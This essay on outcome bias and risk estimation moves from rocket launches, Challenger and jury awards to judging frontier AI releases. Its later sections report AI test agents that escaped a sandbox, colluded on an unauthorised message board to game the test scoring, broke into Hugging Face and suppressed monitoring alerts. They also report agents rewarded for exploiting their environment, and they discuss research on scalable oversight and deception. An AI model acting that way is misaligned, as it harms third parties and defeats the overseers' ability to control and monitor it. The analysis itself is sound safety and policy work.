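Benjamin and colleagues compared the total early risk of whole launch programmes with the part that came from causes analysts already understood. The total was about 10 times the understood part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, 5 times for the Shuttle and 3 times for the American Atlas rocket. The two were almost equal for Delta, which engineers had developed from an older rocket by replacing its unreliable parts. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for unknown risks before comparing an estimate with a threshold. With the Shuttle's factor of 5, a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 for a new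 design would count as 1 in 200.

### Strategic, invented and unreliable numbers

People who want a project to go ahead have a reason to write down a low figure. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers either wanted to reassure the government and keep their funding or sincerely believed their number. A written record can't make people honest, but it can make a strategic estimate easier to catch, as the Air Force caught the one for the boosters. This works only if the record includes the data as well as the conclusion and someone other than the sponsor reads it.

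Recording the grounds for an estimate also helps expose invented figures. If Arthur Compton had been required to give grounds for his figure of three in a million for the Trinity test, he would apparently have had no calculation to support it.

Honest estimates can be badly wrong too. According to Jones, a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's head feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the risk analysis. Six of the seven attempted Moon landings then succeeded, which seemed to show that NASA could do without such analysis. That record would have been almost impossible if each mission had only a 5% chance, so the estimate was far too low for the missions NASA flew. But Jones credits Apollo's success to the engineers' early awareness of the danger, which led them to design cautiously. He blames the Shuttle's dangerous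 design on the decision to stop analysing risk, though he acknowledges that political pressure to cut launch costs played a part.

Without estimates, officials have to rely on unstated judgments, which are no more accurate. When Feynman asked about the Shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, its managers at 1 in 100,000 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. None of these figures is very reliable alone, but a disagreement of a thousandfold or more would have shown anyone deciding on a launch that the risk was poorly understood.

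### When juries punish the analysis

Written estimates can also end up in court. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises two experiments with almost 700 Americans eligible for jury service. Participants read about a car maker that had rejected a safer electrical design, which would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths. They then chose whether to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to any compensation for the victims.

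| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the size of the court's compensation award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the government's safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
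| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's method paid the most. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure served as an anchor, a number jurors felt they had to exceed to send a message.

Real juries have reacted in similar ways. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi describes a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over a door latch that the company could have improved for 50 cents per vehicle plus a one-time cost of $100,000. He thinks jurors compare the 50 cents with one identifiable death and ignore how unlikely the death was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, MacCoun finds the experimental result unsurprising after the public anger at Ford, which had used such an analysis to reject an $11 safety change to its Pinto.

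In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel-tank fire. An internal memo had put the benefit of preventing such fires at $2.20 to $2.40 a car, and moving the tank would have cost $8.59. But the memo valued each life at about one thirty-fifth of what economists would have used at the time of the trial. Using the economists' figure, Viscusi calculates a benefit of $77 a car, so the change was well worth making. The jury may have punished the company for doing the calculation, but outsiders could find the mistake only because somebody had written the calculation down.

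Before General Motors recalled cars in 2014 for faulty ignition switches that had caused at least 13 deaths, it had told its officials to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi found no sign of a risk analysis in the company's 315-page investigation. He infers that car makers had probably learned from earlier verdicts not to write such analyses down. He proposes a legal safe harbour that would stop anyone from using an analysis against a company if the analysis followed federal procedures and used the government's current value for a life, then $9.1 million. This protection would help people judge the gamble only if regulators could still see the record.

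Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises the wider programme of jury research to which Viscusi contributed, which Exxon largely paid for while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion. The simulated trials were very short and left out arguments that defendants would make in court. Real punitive awards are also infrequent. Florida had about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those were in product cases. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that a written analysis can increase a penalty, but not that it often does. Even a rare verdict of billions of dollars could discourage companies from recording their estimates, including AI developers that now publish risk reports.

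### Thresholds agreed ahead of time

After the dispute over the Brookhaven collider, Kent proposed that people agree on acceptable risks before anyone plans an experiment. Researchers would study well in advance whether the experiment could meet the limit, and the debate would include experts with no stake in the experiment. The 1975 reactor study had also left others to decide what risk was acceptable.

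Kent's own attempt at a threshold began with British rules for nuclear waste, which in effect forbade a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. That limit is an expected loss of 0.000005 lives a year. Extinction would have killed the six billion people then alive, so the same limit on expected loss allows a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 10^15. If future generations count equally, and ten billion people live at any time for another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of about 10^17 lives, and the allowed yearly risk falls to about 1 in 10^22.

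People at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

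These candidate limits differ by a factor of ten trillion. Physicists who choose among them after building the machine will be tempted to pick one that lets it run. But a limit agreed early may be impossible to meet. Ord and colleagues' formula implies that anyone who gives a safety argument even a tiny chance of being flawed will struggle to show that a risk is below 1 in 10^15. Kent accepts that strict limits might delay or prevent some experiments. He thinks more theoretical work and cautious preliminary runs could have lowered the risk bounds at Brookhaven considerably. He also doubts that everyone would ever agree on one number and concedes that a limit based only on deaths leaves out the benefits.

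### Do written records make judges fairer?

Records can correct a judgment made in hindsight. Jones recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first accepted the Challenger commission's view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules. After her own investigation, she concluded that they had followed the rules and that NASA had gradually come to treat O-ring erosion as normal. Her conclusion shifts much of the blame from individual managers to the organisation.

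A written estimate does not remove outcome bias, however. Baron and Hershey's participants knew the exact risk, which most historical records do not include, and still judged decisions by their results.

Timing may matter more, since the players in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game punished more fairly when they had to decide before seeing the roll. An independent panel could likewise grade a decision from its written record before the launch or experiment, and a later inquiry would have to justify any change to that grade. The inquiry could lower the grade if an accident revealed something the managers had left out of the record, such as the booster data that NASA set aside, but not merely because people had died. The dice game is only weak evidence that such a panel would work for a rocket, because the game involved a few dollars and a choice that took seconds.

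## Judging releases of frontier AI models

AI companies release new models every few months. People who argue about the next release often point to the earlier ones, much as NASA officials pointed to 24 safe Shuttle flights. Their argument has four steps:

1. People said that earlier models were too dangerous to release.
2. Companies released them, and no catastrophe followed.
3. So it was acceptable to release them.
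4. So it will be acceptable to release the next one.

Outcome bias about AI releases usually appears in passing remarks. *Mythical monster*, the article that compared Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-2, came close to this mistake. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's model had improved itself so fast that it left the others behind. That was a fair criticism of people who had expected such a leap by then, but it doesn't show that the releases were good bets.

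Some reasons for not worrying about AI don't depend on the record of past releases. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could defend themselves with other powerful AIs.

OpenAI argued more carefully from experience in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had held GPT-2 back when it expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before. If the next model is only slightly more capable, a developer who has watched millions of people use the last one has evidence about how people will misuse the new one and which safeguards will fail.

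### Testing the steps

The first step conflates warnings about different things. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it feared misuse such as fake news, not mass death. Other warnings concerned models that did not yet exist. The open letter of March 2023, for example, called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, so GPT-4's harmless release does not contradict its warning.

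The second step is true of catastrophes but leaves out smaller harms. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. If the states are right, these harms are scattered among a vast number of users and easy to miss, like the cancers downwind of Trinity.

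Many worried people would also have predicted no catastrophe so far. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. If the risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years, humanity would still have a 96% chance of surviving the first four. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to come later, in which case quiet early years are even weaker evidence against his estimate.

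Judging a release by whether the model turned out to be harmful is outcome bias. Two developers that release models without testing them take the same gamble, even if only one of the models turns out to be harmful.

The fourth step depends on how much we can infer about the next release from a record without catastrophes. Suppose that companies have released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as about 10% per release. If the risk were 1%, there would be a 74% chance of 30 safe releases, and a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe.

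Even the 10% limit assumes that every release was equally risky. If only the last two models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the other 28 provide no evidence about that danger, and the record rules out only risks above 78% per release. For this purpose, a billion conversations with one model are also closer to one trial than to a billion, because all its users are exposed to the same hidden flaws.

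On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. Even a hundred harmless releases of models like Sol would therefore not show how risky it is to release a model that can.

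A better version of the argument would count small failures as well as catastrophes. Suppose there are usually 100 minor incidents for every catastrophe. If 30 releases had passed without a minor incident, the upper limit on the risk per release would be about 10% for a minor incident and 0.1% for a catastrophe. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, documented dozens of minor incidents across all the major companies in a report on frontier risks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

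### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that prompted METR's call for investigations shows the opposite mistake, judging a decision too harshly because it went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by themselves with software tools, in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, where they gained control of parts of its systems and copied four private collections of code. KQED reported that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

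OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work at its offices for six days, according to beSpacific's copy of the METR report (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system.

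The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so their findings explain the attack but can't settle whether OpenAI should have run the test. A commenter on a forum copy of the report called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access American air-crash investigators get.

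Judging the decision to run the test requires a list of what people at OpenAI knew beforehand. Most entries below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The first comes from a New York Times article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and the newspaper's reporters saw the emails.

| 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
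|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warned executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. | Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. | Tests continued. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents in a security test. | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
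| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service. | Staff took it offline, and over two days they restricted how agents could use it. |
| 7 July | | Security tests resumed. |

The attack began the next day, when agents found a different flaw in the same service. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

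OpenAI says it runs such tests because it needs to know what a model can do before release so that it can design safeguards, and that it switches off the usual safeguards because they would hide the model's full ability. The tests are useful, since a company that skipped them would know less about the risk of its releases. OpenAI also writes that the flaw the agents used was previously unknown, and that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' messages to one another meant. It accepts that, with "the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

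### Was it foreseeable?

Soon after the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "unprecedented" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state also claimed that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

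Both descriptions are partly true. Nobody could have predicted which flaw the agents would find or which company they would attack. But on 6 July OpenAI could easily foresee that agents told to hack might get out of their sandbox, because some had reached the internet in May and others had since taken over an internal service. That was the danger that mattered for the decision to resume.

OpenAI could also easily have monitored the agents without blocking them, and it would still have been able to measure their abilities. Its report finds that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Yet The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites people who told Reuters that the tests ran on a system the company did not monitor by default. If a manager had thought there was a 1 in 10 chance of another escape, waiting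 a few days to add monitoring would have been the better choice, even if the agents had stayed in the sandbox all week.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI is weaker than it first appears. The emails might never have become news if nobody had hacked Hugging Face, and outsiders don't know how many similar warnings preceded tests that went well. But these warnings identified the actual weakness, and the executives reportedly replied about the schedule, not the danger. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no security measures in response.

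Bonta also described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". Only those that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, by 7 July are relevant to its decision that day. Boone reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both came after the attack. They may be good reasons for a court to order changes, as California wants, but they are not evidence of what managers knew in July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had been probing the site since May, but this too is relevant only if OpenAI knew or should have known about it by 7 July.

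OpenAI has responded that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. Google, Meta and Anthropic have reported similar escapes, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). The response is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, but a poor defence of the July decision, because the more common such escapes were, the less surprising another one should have been.

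The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted OpenAI's management replaced. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he compared the warning emails to the Ford Pinto scandal and expected high punitive damages. One test of such a judgment is whether the critic would have demanded the same on the same emails if the agents had never got out. A practical danger is that AI companies could learn from large damages awards, as car makers seem to have done, to keep warnings out of writing.

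Running security tests on powerful models was defensible, but resuming them on 7 July without better monitoring was a poor decision given what the company as a whole knew. It would have been a poor decision even if the attack had failed. Blame is harder to assign because executives had the emails, one team had seen agents reach the internet, and the on-call staff had dealt with the June alarm. Perhaps no one had all the warnings, but a company that runs dangerous tests is responsible for bringing them together.

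OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Chinese news site Phoenix (2026) reported that by the end of September the company had paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra. Dillon and Tinsley's research on near misses suggests that a label like "warning shot" makes people more careful.

### What developers write down before a release

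The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A count of harmless releases therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, and the records companies publish with their releases can leave them out too.

| Record | Does it give a probability of disaster? | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| System card, published with a model to describe its tests | No, it mainly gives test results | Not by itself |
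| Capability rating, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" | No | Yes, a level of ability that requires safeguards |
| Risk report, such as Anthropic's | In words | Not as a number |
| Reports by outside evaluators inside the company | Not required | No |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High" in a dangerous ability, and also during development for one rated "Critical". The UK institute considers its December results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models for cybersecurity. Ratings are useful because testers can check an ability much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But a rating doesn't help the company decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

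Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader might take that to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 on the first reading and one on the second. The wording is too vague for a later judge to say whether the company was wrong.

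Outside evaluators can record dissent that a company might leave out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, but each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter because an assessment published after a release has gone well or badly will reach readers who already know the result.

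### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote the 2005 paper on doomsday catastrophes, wants AI companies to publish an estimate of the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks, ends with humanity losing control. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with three students, calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton.

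"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studied a plan in which people use a trusted AI to supervise a somewhat stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. In its experiments, models played games in which one side tries to deceive the other, for example by hiding a malicious flaw in code. Based on the results, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game, when the stronger AI was ahead by 400 Elo points. In chess, a gap that size means the stronger player scores about 10 of every 11 points. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, has put the Compton constant, his term for the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in humans losing control, above 90%.

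Other people can dispute this estimate more easily than the phrase "very low" because it has a number, named authors and published reasons. The weakest step in the argument is the one from a few games to the fate of humanity, since companies might find better ways to supervise AI or decide not to build systems they can't control. Ord and colleagues' formula applies to alarming arguments as well as reassuring ones. A reader who gives Tegmark's argument an even chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 90% if it is and 10% if it isn't, should put the overall risk at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%.

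The name "Compton constant" is slightly unfortunate, since Compton apparently had no calculation behind his figure. Companies asked for a Compton constant could easily supply a number that sounds acceptable without a calculation behind it. Nobody has an argument about advanced AI comparable to the one that ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

### The cost of holding back

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report is useful because it records this disagreement before anyone knows the result. If a company releases such a model and nothing happens, these employees will look like alarmists, and if something goes wrong, people will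 forget the colleagues who thought they could fix it. The result won't show how good their reasons were in November in either case.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Patients wait longer for treatments it might help find, and network defenders go without a tool that could find flaws before attackers do. Staff may also keep using the model inside the company, where outsiders see less of it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the July break-in supports that.

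Suppose that delaying a model by a year would cause 10,000 deaths by slowing medical research, and that releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. The expected number of deaths from release is 100,000. If a year's work on safeguards would halve the risk, the delay would prevent 50,000 deaths on average and is clearly justified. If a rival will release a similar model next month anyway, the delay might remove only a twentieth of the risk, which would prevent 5,000 deaths on average, fewer than the 10,000 the delay would cause.

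An agreement among developers could keep a rival from cancelling out the benefit of a delay. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

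Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. More reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for exploiting their own environment.

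A limit agreed before a model is built would make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the model is safe enough. But OpenAI's limits would change over time, and the people who most want to pass the next limit would help set it. NASA's engine limits also changed, until a cracked engine part could pass. An agreement would need to record each change, with the reasons and objections, and give someone other than the developers the power to refuse the change.
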